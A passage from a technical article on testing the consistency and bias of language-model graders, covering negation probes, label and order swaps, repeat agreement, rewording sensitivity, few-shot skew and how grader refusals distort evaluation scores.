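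*Aligning with Logic* (2024) proposed a simpler measure called negation invariance, the share of judgments that reverse when the question does. It would be 75% in this example. The measure shows how often the grader contradicts itself, but not whether it answers yes to both versions of the question or no to both.

### Three causes of contradiction

The gap measures a preference for "yes" or "no" only if the grader processes the negation. Suppose a grader has no such preference but reads "incorrect" as "correct", and accepts 70% of outputs. It will answer "yes" to both questions for 70% of outputs and "no" to both for the other 30%. The gap is then +40 points, which looks like a strong preference for "yes" but reflects the grader's acceptance rate.

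A contradiction can also come from genuine uncertainty, when an output is so close to the grader's threshold that small changes in the prompt tip the verdict. Easy items with known answers, such as simple sums, half of them right and half wrong, help to tell the three causes apart:

| Cause | Easy correct items | Easy incorrect items | Borderline items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for "no" | No to both | No to both | No to both |
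| Negation ignored | Yes to both | No to both | Same answer to both |
| Uncertainty | Consistent acceptance | Consistent rejection | A mix of all four outcomes |

A grader's weak preference for "no" may appear only on borderline items, where it answers "no" to both the question and its reverse more often than "yes" to both. Repeating the original question shows how many contradictions to expect from instability alone.

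Even recent models often fail to process negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the six open models, repetition became more frequent as confidence in the original answer rose, the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty were the cause. These rates may not carry over to graders, because the questions are not grading prompts and are odd enough that a model might take the "not" for a typing error.

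*NegT2IBench* (2026) tested models that check whether an image meets a stated requirement. A model should reverse its answer whenever the question is negated. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the requirements. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for only 40.7%, mostly because it gave the negated question the same answer as the affirmative one.

### Separate accuracies for "yes" and "no"

When the right answers are known, a developer can also calculate accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) does this for 29 models. Its 14,320 prompts test whether a conclusion follows from statements containing words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if Savir is probably going to be at a party, is it true that he might be there? The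 negated version replaces "true" with "false". Ten of the 13 inference patterns are valid.

"Yes" is the right answer to an affirmative question about a valid inference and to a negated question about an invalid one. Acc(Yes) is the average of the model's accuracies on these two groups, and Acc(No) is the average for the other two groups, where "no" is right. The model's bias is Acc(Yes) − Acc(No). If every answer is "yes" or "no", the bias equals the share of inferences that get "yes" to both questions minus the share that get "no" to both, calculated separately for valid and invalid inferences and then averaged. Hasan and colleagues call the lower of the two accuracies the competence floor.

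The smallest model in the Qwen 3 family shows why the floor is useful:

| Qwen 3 0.6B | Accuracy on affirmative questions | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inferences | 99.7% (right answer "yes") | 16.0% (right answer "no") |
| Invalid inferences | 3.0% (right answer "no") | 87.8% (right answer "yes") |

The model says "yes" to almost everything, with an Acc(Yes) of 94% and an Acc(No) of 9.5%. Its overall accuracy of 54.8% hides this bias and looks like weak but real ability. The model says "yes" to valid and invalid inferences alike, which suggests a preference for the word rather than a failure to process negation. The lower of the two accuracies would be 0% for a program that always prints "yes" and 50% for random guessing.

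The floor does not penalise leniency in the same way. If the lenient grader from the earlier example reversed its verdict perfectly, Acc(Yes) and Acc(No) would both equal its balanced accuracy of 60.5%. A difference between them therefore means that the grader answers the two questions inconsistently, which a low threshold alone would not cause.

Fifteen of the 29 models were biased toward "yes" and 14 toward "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned slightly toward "yes" (+0.10), while Claude Opus 4.7 leaned toward "no" (−0.25). Only nine models had a floor above 50%, and Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 67.5%.

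These low floors probably understate what the strongest models can do, because some of the negated questions are not true opposites. Knowing that Savir might be at the party doesn't tell us whether it is true or false that he will probably be there. "No" is therefore a reasonable answer both to "Is it true that he will probably be there?" and to "Is it false?", but the benchmark counts the second "no" as an error. Gemma 4 31B correctly answered about 98% of affirmative questions about both valid and invalid inferences, but only 37% of negated questions about invalid inferences, its weakest group. Its accuracy over both forms was 100% when the questions used "valid" and "invalid", which are opposites here, compared with 85% when they used "true" and "false". Opus 4.7's accuracy barely changed (84% against 83%), so ambiguous opposites can't be the whole explanation. The biased small models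 also failed on affirmative questions alone, where only ten of the 29 had a floor above 50%.

A grader that answers "no" to both "Is this good?" and "Is this bad?" may be consistent, because an output can be neither. A test that reverses the question should therefore define the criterion so that every output either meets it or doesn't.

### "Incorrect" or "not correct"

The form of the negation also matters. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with the same questions written with "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not". Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%.

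Random guessing would have given about 50%, so scores near 20% evidently came from a different reading of the question. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that he will be there?" often invites agreement, like "He'll be there, won't he?", so "yes" may mean that the statement is correct. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the questions with a prefix and to 84.5% of those with "not", which fits this reading.

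"Incorrect" is therefore the better choice for the main probe. Running "not correct" as well is a useful control, because if a grader reverses its verdict properly with "incorrect" but fails to with "not correct", the ambiguous phrase is the likely cause. However, four of the 29 models did slightly better with "not" than with the antonym.

### When the verdict fails but the judgment survives

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, measured how much worse a grader gets at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the question is negated. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered benchmark questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, then judged their own answers. Each answer's score was how strongly the model favoured the response meaning "correct" over the one meaning "incorrect". They evaluated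 these scores by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which reflects how reliably correct answers score higher than incorrect ones. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the grader tends to rank incorrect answers higher.

Across 14 combinations of model and benchmark, the average AUROC was 0.788 for "Is the proposed answer correct?" and 0.665 for "Is the proposed answer incorrect?". A constant preference for "no" can't explain this drop, since it would shift every score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The negated question disrupted either the models' judgments or how they expressed them.

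The drop in scores varied widely. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.898 on grade-school mathematics whether or not the question was reversed. On the general knowledge benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.757 to 0.351, fairly close to the 0.243 (1 − 0.757) it would have scored by ignoring the negation completely. The models' average score also fell from 0.894 to 0.782 for judging whether responses were safe, and from 0.864 to 0.627 for judging whether one statement followed from another.

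Jang and colleagues then trained a linear predictor on the model's internal activations under the ordinary question to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its AUROC was 0.815 under the ordinary question but only 0.650 under the negated one. By comparing activations for the same input under different instructions, they found a small set of directions, typically eight, along which the activations changed with the instruction. Removing these directions from the predictor raised its AUROC on the negated question to 0.802. They found the directions without using the negated correctness question, although they did use negated questions from the other two tasks.

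In another test, they trained the predictor on the model's own answers to "correct?" instead of the benchmark's labels. Even where the two verdicts contradicted each other, the adjusted predictor identified the answer to "correct?" with an AUROC of 0.953. This suggests that many contradictions arose because the model's answers failed to express a judgment that was still present in its activations. The evidence comes from fairly small models, and the method requires access to activations, which most users of commercial graders don't have.

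The results give those users a reason to be careful about averaging the two answers. In all 14 combinations, verdicts on the negated question were no better than verdicts on the ordinary one, and sometimes they were far worse. If a grader can't process the negation, averaging mixes a usable verdict with a bad one.

### Changing the answer labels

Another set of controls replaces "yes" and "no" with other labels. In *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked Llama 2 7B whether short excerpts from film reviews were "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It was right on 100% of positive excerpts and 15% of negative ones because it preferred the letter B. It still preferred B when they swapped the labels to make B "Negative", and when they then printed option (B) first. With the labels "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", accuracy was 75% on positive excerpts and 96% on negative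 ones.

Labels meant to be neutral can still affect a grader's verdicts, so a developer should try each label with each meaning. In the study by Jang and colleagues, replacing "yes" and "no" with A and B lowered the average AUROC from 0.788 to 0.744, while 1 and 0 left it about the same, at 0.794. Swapping the meanings of the words did much more harm: AUROC was 0.617 when "no" meant correct and "yes" meant incorrect, and 0.593 when "false" meant correct. When 0 meant correct, it was still 0.769. Words whose ordinary meaning conflicts with the instructions seem to cause more trouble than digits, so a failure with swapped words does not prove that the grader is biased under normal instructions.

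The same test works on numerical scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed scoring rubrics so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, then converted the scores back by subtracting them from 6. They compared agreement between the two directions with agreement between two runs of the normal rubric. On summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in both directions 80.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. When they repeated the normal rubric, the figures were 97.7% and 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 16.9 points for Gemma-4-31B and about 4 for GPT-5.4. Agreement was lower after reversal than on a plain repeat in 34 of the 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, though the difference was sometimes tiny. A polarity probe needs the same baseline, because a grader can contradict itself even when the wording doesn't change.

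The order in which the answers are printed can also affect the verdict. In a yes/no question, the verdict, the answer word and the word's place in the instructions usually change together. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied them separately in questions that asked ten models whether they approved of or opposed a course of action in moral dilemmas. With "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91, on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to everything. The published components imply that printing "no" first reduced the bias to −0.49. With A and B as labels, the model had no clear preference for affirming or denying, so the bias came from the words and their positions.

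GPT-5.6 Luna without extended reasoning had the opposite profile. Its bias with "yes" and "no" was only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary polarity probe. When Huang used A and B and balanced their meanings and order, Luna showed a preference of +0.42 for whichever option affirmed the question. A preference for the word "no" may have cancelled a preference for affirming, or the neutral labels themselves may have brought out the preference for affirming. Either way, the bias would have little effect on the pass rate of a team that always asks Luna yes/no questions, but a team that switches to letters should run the probe again.

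*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) measured yes/no bias in models answering questions about stories in several languages. With plain questions, every combination of model and language was biased toward "no". Putting the key term inside a negation reversed the bias in 19 of 48 combinations, so a developer can't assume that a correction measured with one question will suit another.

### When a changed decision is a failure

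Studies count reversals in different ways, and a high rate may be good or bad. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option a developer supplies and generate no text. Developers use them to moderate content and route support requests. When the researchers added "Is it false that" to yes/no questions, one model in the LAYA family changed its decision on 98% of items, which looks like near-perfect handling of negation.

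A 98% rate of change means that the model's raw answer almost never changed, because the researchers converted each answer back to the original question before counting. If a model gives a 70% probability of "yes" to "Is it false that the request is authorised?", the converted probability that the request is authorised is 30%. A model that understood the negation would reach the same converted decision both times, so its rate of change would be close to zero. Accuracy was 64.2% on the original questions and 35.8% on the negated ones, which add up to 100%, as they should if the answers stay the same while the right answers reverse. Telling the model to pay attention to the negation made no difference.

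Azizi and colleagues also swapped the names of the options while leaving their written definitions correct. The LAYA model's accuracy fell from 85% to 14% because it followed the names rather than the definitions. A rival model, VON, stayed at 85% because its software never shows it the names when definitions are available. But VON failed to process negation, with a 97% rate of change. A grader that passes a label swap can still fail a polarity probe, so developers need to run both.

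### Consistent and wrong

The polarity probe can detect a preference for a word, but a grader that favours one verdict under both questions looks perfectly consistent. For example, a program that always answers "yes" to "Is this correct?" and "no" to "Is this incorrect?" consistently accepts every output. Its gap is zero, but its J is also zero. Likewise, a real grader with a very low threshold for acceptance can reverse its answer every time and still accept most bad outputs.

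A grader can also apply the wrong standard consistently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes this point about models that estimate how much people value different items. A model's answers may all fit a single set of dollar values and still differ from the values people would give themselves. In grading, a model that rates confident writing as accurate could call the same false answer "correct" and "not incorrect" every time. Finding that error requires testing the grader on outputs whose correctness has been established independently.

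## Does the verdict survive repetition, rewording and new examples?

Repeating a question, rewording it, changing the worked examples beside it or swapping the order of two candidate responses should not change a grader's verdict, whereas reversing the question should reverse it. Repetition is the check to run first because the other checks and the polarity probe need it as a baseline.

### Repeating the identical prompt

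Repeat agreement is how often a grader gives the same verdict when given the identical prompt again. Developers usually set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, and expect identical verdicts. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested that expectation by sending each comparison ten times to four graders on Google's cloud platform. The main test used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts on which a grader compares each model's answer with a fixed baseline answer. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely cause, which Ayyagari treats as a hypothesis, is that cloud servers process many requests together, which slightly changes the rounding in each calculation. The true rates may be higher, because the platform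 may have returned stored answers to some repeats.

Repeated runs disagree mostly on close calls. In a pilot with 50 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of them. On the other ten, two runs disagreed 32% of the time, or 6.4% across all 50. Most of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models in the top three and top five on every run, although with the two Sonnet graders, one of those sets differed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

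Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. The median was only 4% for one grader and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions produced most of the instability. The order of the responses also varied at random between runs, so these figures include the effect of any preference for a position. On average, it took eleven repeats for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time.

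Yagubyan also tried a second prompt template with the same meaning on ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Some of these changes may not be due to the wording, because when the grader is nearly split on a question, rerunning the same template can also change the majority verdict of 20 runs.

### Separating noise from wording

A little algebra shows how much noise matters. Suppose a grader accepts an output with probability p under one wording and q under another, and that each call is independent. Two calls with the first wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two calls with the second agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². One call with each wording gives agreement with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two repeat agreements from the agreement across wordings leaves

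−(p − q)²

If p and q are both 0.7, the wording has no effect, yet the two wordings produce different verdicts 42% of the time. A developer could mistake this noise for sensitivity to wording. Repeats of either wording also disagree 42% of the time, so the difference between the two disagreement rates is correctly zero.

Noise can also hide a real effect. If a grader always accepts an output under the first wording and always rejects it under the second, the difference is −1, the largest possible. If randomness changes the acceptance probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the wording still determines which verdict is more likely, but the difference shrinks to −0.16.

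### Twenty-five graders under two wordings

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this difference for 25 graders on 880 items from existing human-labelled datasets. The items are 250 statements to mark as factually correct or not, 250 summaries to rate for coherence from 1 to 5, 250 pairs of passages from which to pick the more relevant one, and 130 pairs of responses from which to pick the better one.

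Each grader judged each item under two of five instruction templates, twice per template. One pair of templates for factuality was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO". No template reversed the question. All graders ran at a temperature of zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't accept that setting. The benchmark's main measure is agreement across wordings minus agreement across repeats, so −0.05 means rewording changes five more verdicts per 100 than repetition does. The table shows the average drops in agreement as positive numbers.

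| Task | Graders counted | Average loss from rewording | Clearly above 0.02 after clustering by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | 0.034 | No |

The last column accounts for similarities between graders from the same vendor. Seven of the 25 graders come from Alibaba, and models from one vendor share training data and methods, so seven similar results from them are weaker evidence than seven independent ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore grouped the graders by vendor when they calculated the margins of error, which made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger.

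The average loss still differs from zero on all four tasks, but that test is easy to pass because the formula counts any real difference between two wordings as a loss. The researchers also tested whether the loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest effect they considered important in practice, though they chose that threshold after seeing the first grader's results. The loss is significantly above 0.02 for coherence and factuality. Preference narrowly misses significance, with a p-value of 0.042 before correction for testing four tasks and about 0.08 after it, and relevance is not close. These results don't show that rewording is harmless for preference or relevance, since the loss on both could easily be larger than 0.02.

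The two wordings in each pair may not be perfectly equivalent. The researchers checked that both templates called for the same labels and pointed in the same direction, but nobody independently checked that all forty pairs call for the same judgment. Most of the templates are close paraphrases, so a team that rewrites its whole rubric can probably expect larger losses. The study covers only English and includes no OpenAI models.

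### Why ratings move more than choices

Coherence was the only task with five possible answers, and a small shift in judgment is more likely to change the answer on a five-point scale than on a yes/no question. To measure this effect, Bellibatlu and colleagues converted ratings of 4 and 5 to "high" and the rest to "low", then recalculated the loss. It fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so the width of the scale accounts for about 59% of the original loss, though a different cut-off would have given a different share. After the conversion, the loss for coherence was about 1.3 times that for factuality, down from three times.

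Most of the changes were small. Gemma 4 31B gave the same rating under both wordings for 85% of summaries, but its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.94. One-point changes may be tolerable if a team averages coherence ratings, but some of them will change the verdict if it passes every summary rated 4 or above.

Converting a scale to yes/no can hide instability in a grader's judgment without reducing it. If a grader's confidence in "yes" falls from 95% to 60%, its most probable answer is still "yes", so the recorded verdict does not change. This could partly explain the small losses on the two-option tasks.

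The range of the grading scale matters too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on every scale. They converted the scores to a common range and calculated an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the scores match exactly. It averaged 0.95 for judging whether text was toxic but only 0.74 for rating open-ended answers from MT-Bench. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement may be random variation that would also appear between two runs on the same scale.

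Twelve people also scored 150 of the items on all three scales. Agreement between average human and model scores was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). Agreement was higher on 0–100 than on 0–10, so a narrower range is not always better, and on the MT-Bench items the 0–10 scale had the highest agreement. It is safest to validate a grader on the scale it will use and not to compare its scores with results from another scale.

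### When a small loss means little

A near-zero loss can come from a stable grader or from one too noisy to have much agreement left to lose. Two graders of coherence show the difference:

| Grader | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (one of two hosted versions) | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.002 |

A user who rewords the prompt once would see slightly more rating changes from DeepSeek V4 Flash than from Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek gave a different rating to 37% of summaries even when the prompt stayed the same. The loss alone is misleading here, because by that measure DeepSeek looks almost immune to rewording and Llama looks the worst of the 25 models.

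For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded results with repeat agreement below 0.90 from their averages. The rule removed 11 of 98 combinations of grader and task, six of them for coherence. It also raised the headline figure, the loss for coherence, which is 0.158 with those results included. The order of the four tasks is the same either way.

Even when repeat agreement is high, the measure can reward a grader that gives the same answer to everything. A program that always prints "yes" gets a perfect loss of zero. The researchers checked whether any real grader scored well this way and found none. The most lopsided spread of answers was equivalent to a 70/30 split between two options.

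The measure doesn't use human labels, so it is easy to run on unlabelled outputs, but accuracy needs a separate test. On coherence, only six of the 25 graders matched the human rating more than 40% of the time, and a program that always answered "4" would have matched it 35% of the time.

### The same grader inside an agent harness

Some teams run their graders through an agent harness, which is software that manages a model's prompts and tools, instead of calling the model directly. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 both ways. The harness handled items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature.

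| Task | Connection | Repeat agreement | Agreement across wordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Direct | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Coherence | Harness | 0.684 | 0.560 | 0.124 |
| Factuality | Direct | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Factuality | Harness | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

In the harness, the grader was less consistent on all four tasks. Repeat agreement fell more than agreement across wordings, so the gap between them shrank by between 40% and about 85%. Someone who tested only in the harness might conclude that rewording hardly affects Haiku 4.5's verdicts, and someone who tested only the direct connection would expect much more consistent verdicts than the harness produces.

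The two conditions differ in batching as well as in the connection, which the paper describes as the only difference. A grader that handles fifty items together may judge each in light of the others. The comparison also covers only one model and one harness. A developer doesn't need to settle the cause if they measure repeat agreement in the exact setup that will produce the real scores.

### Mostly-yes and mostly-no examples

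Many grading prompts include a few worked examples, each with an output and the correct verdict. Developers add them to explain the criterion, but a model may also pick up how often the correct verdict is "yes". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this by keeping the answers being graded fixed and changing only the examples in the grader's prompt.

The model being graded was a small one that answers questions about videos. The grader, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer without seeing the video. Its verdict was "Yes" or "No", whichever it gave the higher probability. The researchers used four sets of four examples. One set had one "yes" and three "no" verdicts, two sets had two of each, and one had three "yes" and one "no".

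They sampled 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people labelled every answer without seeing the grader's verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements, 30 in one dataset and 28 in the other. The resulting consensus accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers. The published error counts give these rates for the grader:

| Dataset | Examples | Grader accepts | TPR | TNR | d' | c |
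|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 73% | 62% | 0.93 | −0.16 |
| NExT-QA | 2 yes, 2 no | 55.5% | 63% | 54% | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| NExT-QA | 2 yes, 2 no | 55.0% | 68% | 62% | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| NExT-QA | 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 94% | 24% | 0.84 | −1.12 |
| MSVD-QA | 1 yes, 3 no | 64.0% | 76% | 58% | 0.91 | −0.26 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 yes, 2 no | 61.5% | 69% | 52% | 0.56 | −0.23 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 yes, 2 no | 66.0% | 79% | 56% | 0.95 | −0.32 |
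| MSVD-QA | 3 yes, 1 no | 83.0% | 90% | 29% | 0.71 | −0.91 |

With mostly-yes examples, the grader's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. With balanced or mostly-no examples, the rate stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus, and mostly-no examples did not push it below the consensus.

The change is almost entirely in the threshold (c), which drops sharply with mostly-yes examples. Discrimination (d') stays within the range for the other three example sets on both datasets. On NExT-QA, the grader's two rates become nearly the same as those of the lenient grader of programming feedback. That grader's prompt contained an example labelled valid, which may have had a similar effect.

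The balanced sets almost matched the human pass rate on NExT-QA only because wrongful acceptances and rejections nearly cancelled out (40 acceptances against 42 rejections for one set, and 33 against 36 for the other). Between 35% and 41% of the verdicts were wrong.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect runs in one direction because the grader already leans toward "yes", so mostly-yes examples would reinforce the lean while mostly-no examples would first have to overcome it. Their figures give this explanation little support, because with balanced examples the grader accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did and its c was close to zero. They did not record the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which would have allowed a direct test.

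The design was also limited to one small grader and one set of examples for each skewed ratio, so the effect of the ratio can't be separated from the effect of those particular examples or their order. The mostly-yes set also had two questions about the timing of events and one about causes, while the other sets had the reverse. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain the jump, because scores differed by only about nine points between question types. But that figure describes the questions being graded, and the types of question in the examples could affect the grader differently.

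A second check used prompts with only one example. Sets with a "yes" example produced acceptance rates 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA than sets with a "no" example. This fits the main result, but there were only two sets of each kind, and on NExT-QA one of the "no" sets scored slightly above one of the "yes" sets. The target also received the examples in this check, so its answers may have changed along with the grader's standard. Across all five single-example sets, the NExT-QA acceptance rate ranged from 53% to 71%.

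The experiment shows that changing the examples can shift a pass rate by more than most improvements a developer hopes to measure. It does not establish that mostly-no examples are safe, or that three "yes" examples out of four will always inflate scores. A developer can easily balance the examples, then grade the same labelled outputs with several balanced sets to see how much the TPR and TNR change.

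### Swapping the order of two responses

A grader that picks the better of two responses should pick the same one whichever comes first. Running each pair in both orders tests this. When the grader can choose between "much better" and "slightly better", *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a way to separate its preference for a response from its preference for a position. Each verdict is scored from +2 (first position much better) to −2 (second position much better), giving v₁ for the original order and v₂ for the reversed order. The preference for the response that came first in the original order is (v₁ − v₂)/2, and the preference for the first position is (v₁ + v₂)/2. A grader that returns +2 and then 0 has a preference of one point for the response and one point for the position.

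Graders are also less accurate on pairs where their verdict is unstable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four graders agreed with JudgeBench's reference answers on 60% to 69% of pairs whose winner stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs whose winner changed, which is about chance.

The swap test also needs a repeat baseline, in which the grader sees the same pair again in the same order. Across the four graders in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. A grader that ignores the responses and picks the first position with probability r would change its winner whenever it picked the same position twice. That happens with probability r² + (1 − r)², which is at least 50%. The Gemma grader changed its winner in 78.8% of pairs, which fits a grader that picks the first position about 88% of the time. Llama's 47.3% and Qwen's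 42.1% could come from a milder position bias or from ordinary noise, and only a repeat baseline could distinguish the two.

Position bias also varies by task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only about 4 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. When the same model compared SummEval summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with their order in 908 cases. It chose the second position both times in 794 of these cases and the first position both times in one. The other 113 fitted neither pattern.

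## What happens to the score when the grader refuses to grade?

The checks described so far all need a verdict from the grader, but sometimes the grader refuses to judge an output. This is different from a refusal by the target, which the grader may have to judge. If an evaluation program leaves outputs the grader refused to judge out of its average, the target can look considerably safer than it is.

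### Four reasons for a missing verdict

Evaluation code often merges four events that call for different treatment:

| Event | What the program receives | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | Ordinary text such as "I can't help with that" | A classifier or a person reads the text |
| Block by the provider's filter | A status flag, often with no text | The program checks the provider's status field |
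| Unreadable answer | Text without a permitted label | The parser finds no label, and the text is not a refusal |
| Permitted "cannot decide" | A label that the prompt offered | The parser records it as a separate category |

A filter block rarely looks like an error. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) points out that Anthropic's service returns a refusal with status 200, the web's code for success, so the program has to check the `stop_reason` field for the value "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* attributes this flag to classifiers that screen the response as the model produces it, but an older Anthropic page, *Handling stop reasons*, says that Claude refused. The flag alone doesn't show whether the model or a filter stopped the response. Google uses one field for a blocked prompt and another for a blocked response. Bellibatlu and colleagues keep a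 single list of all these flags, because a program that recognises only one provider's wording would report zero refusals for all the others.

Explicit refusals carry no flag, so teams often search for stock phrases. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, looks for phrases such as "i cannot" in the first 20 characters of a response. Its researchers checked by hand that their list covered the refusals in their data, but the rule would miss "Unfortunately, I cannot grade this" because "I cannot" ends after the twentieth character. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to detect refusals and found that it worked better than keywords. A loose parser can do more damage than a missed refusal, because if it takes the first "yes" or "no" in the text, it will record "No, I can't help with that" as a rejection of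 the output being graded.

An answer that can't be parsed is a formatting failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "UNCLEAR" to four factuality prompts that allowed only "YES" or "NO", and Bellibatlu and colleagues counted those answers as malformed. If the prompt had offered "UNCLEAR" as an option, the same answers would have been legitimate abstentions.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, built a checker that can decline to certify a solution. It rewrites the solution as a series of explicit steps, has language models check each step, and certifies the solution only if every check passes. On 185 expert-level problems it certified 105 solutions, of which 91.4% were correct. Reporting both figures matters because a reader who saw only the 91.4% might apply it to all 185. A decline does not establish that the solution is wrong.

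A grader can also fail while returning a permitted label. In *RefusalBench* (2026), graders classified models' responses to biology research prompts, and "non-responsive" was one of the options. Writer's Palmyra X5 assigned that label to 58.1% of 2,298 responses, while two other graders assigned it to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same set. The researchers read some of the responses and found long technical answers, so they concluded that the grader had failed and stopped counting the label as a refusal by the target model. The failure showed up in the disagreement between graders, and no status flag or parser would have caught it.

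### How often graders refuse

The clearest comparison comes from Bellibatlu and colleagues, whose relevance task uses queries about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of the prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other 22 graders refused none.

Graders with zero recorded refusals may still have refused, because the study counts a refusal only if the provider flags it. An explicit refusal in ordinary text would count as malformed output. Gemma 4 31B, for example, had no flagged refusals, but 9.2% of its responses were malformed, and some of those could be refusals.

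Merging the categories would also have misrepresented Sonnet 4.5. Its 1,000 calls on this task produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals (24.9%, slightly above the paper's headline figure) and 168 malformed answers. A program that treated every missing verdict as a formatting error would report a failure rate of 41.7%. Among the calls the grader did not refuse, the formatting failure rate was 22.4%, which is still poor. Better formatting instructions might reduce that 22.4% but probably wouldn't affect the refusals.

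Menezes and colleagues found a smaller but more regular gap while evaluating Manacá, a language model for Brazilian Portuguese. They used Claude to score answers from six models on a Portuguese version of MT-Bench. The safety category had six questions, and Claude refused to score any model's answer to two of them. The average therefore covered four questions instead of six, with no note of this in the report. The researchers then found the same refusals in all eight of their older reports that used this benchmark. They now print the number of scored items beside each average and recommend recording the grader's refusals for each item.

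Other evidence about graders is more limited. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, reports that the cautious design of many models limits their use for judging safety responses, particularly in languages with little training data. There is little evidence about graders that look at images. *UniSAFE* measured refusals by the multimodal models it was testing and found that most of GPT-5's harmless results came from refusals, but this doesn't show how often GPT-5 would refuse to grade.

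Refusals by the models being tested are still informative about graders, because a provider's filters can screen a grading prompt like any other. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which tests models on 610 mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 returned empty refusals on 10 conversations and Claude Fable 5 on 3. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides questions in stories, the filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 and none by Claude Haiku 4.5. Refusal rates can range from negligible to almost total, even among one developer's models, so a team has to measure them with its own prompts.

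### Why missing verdicts are not random

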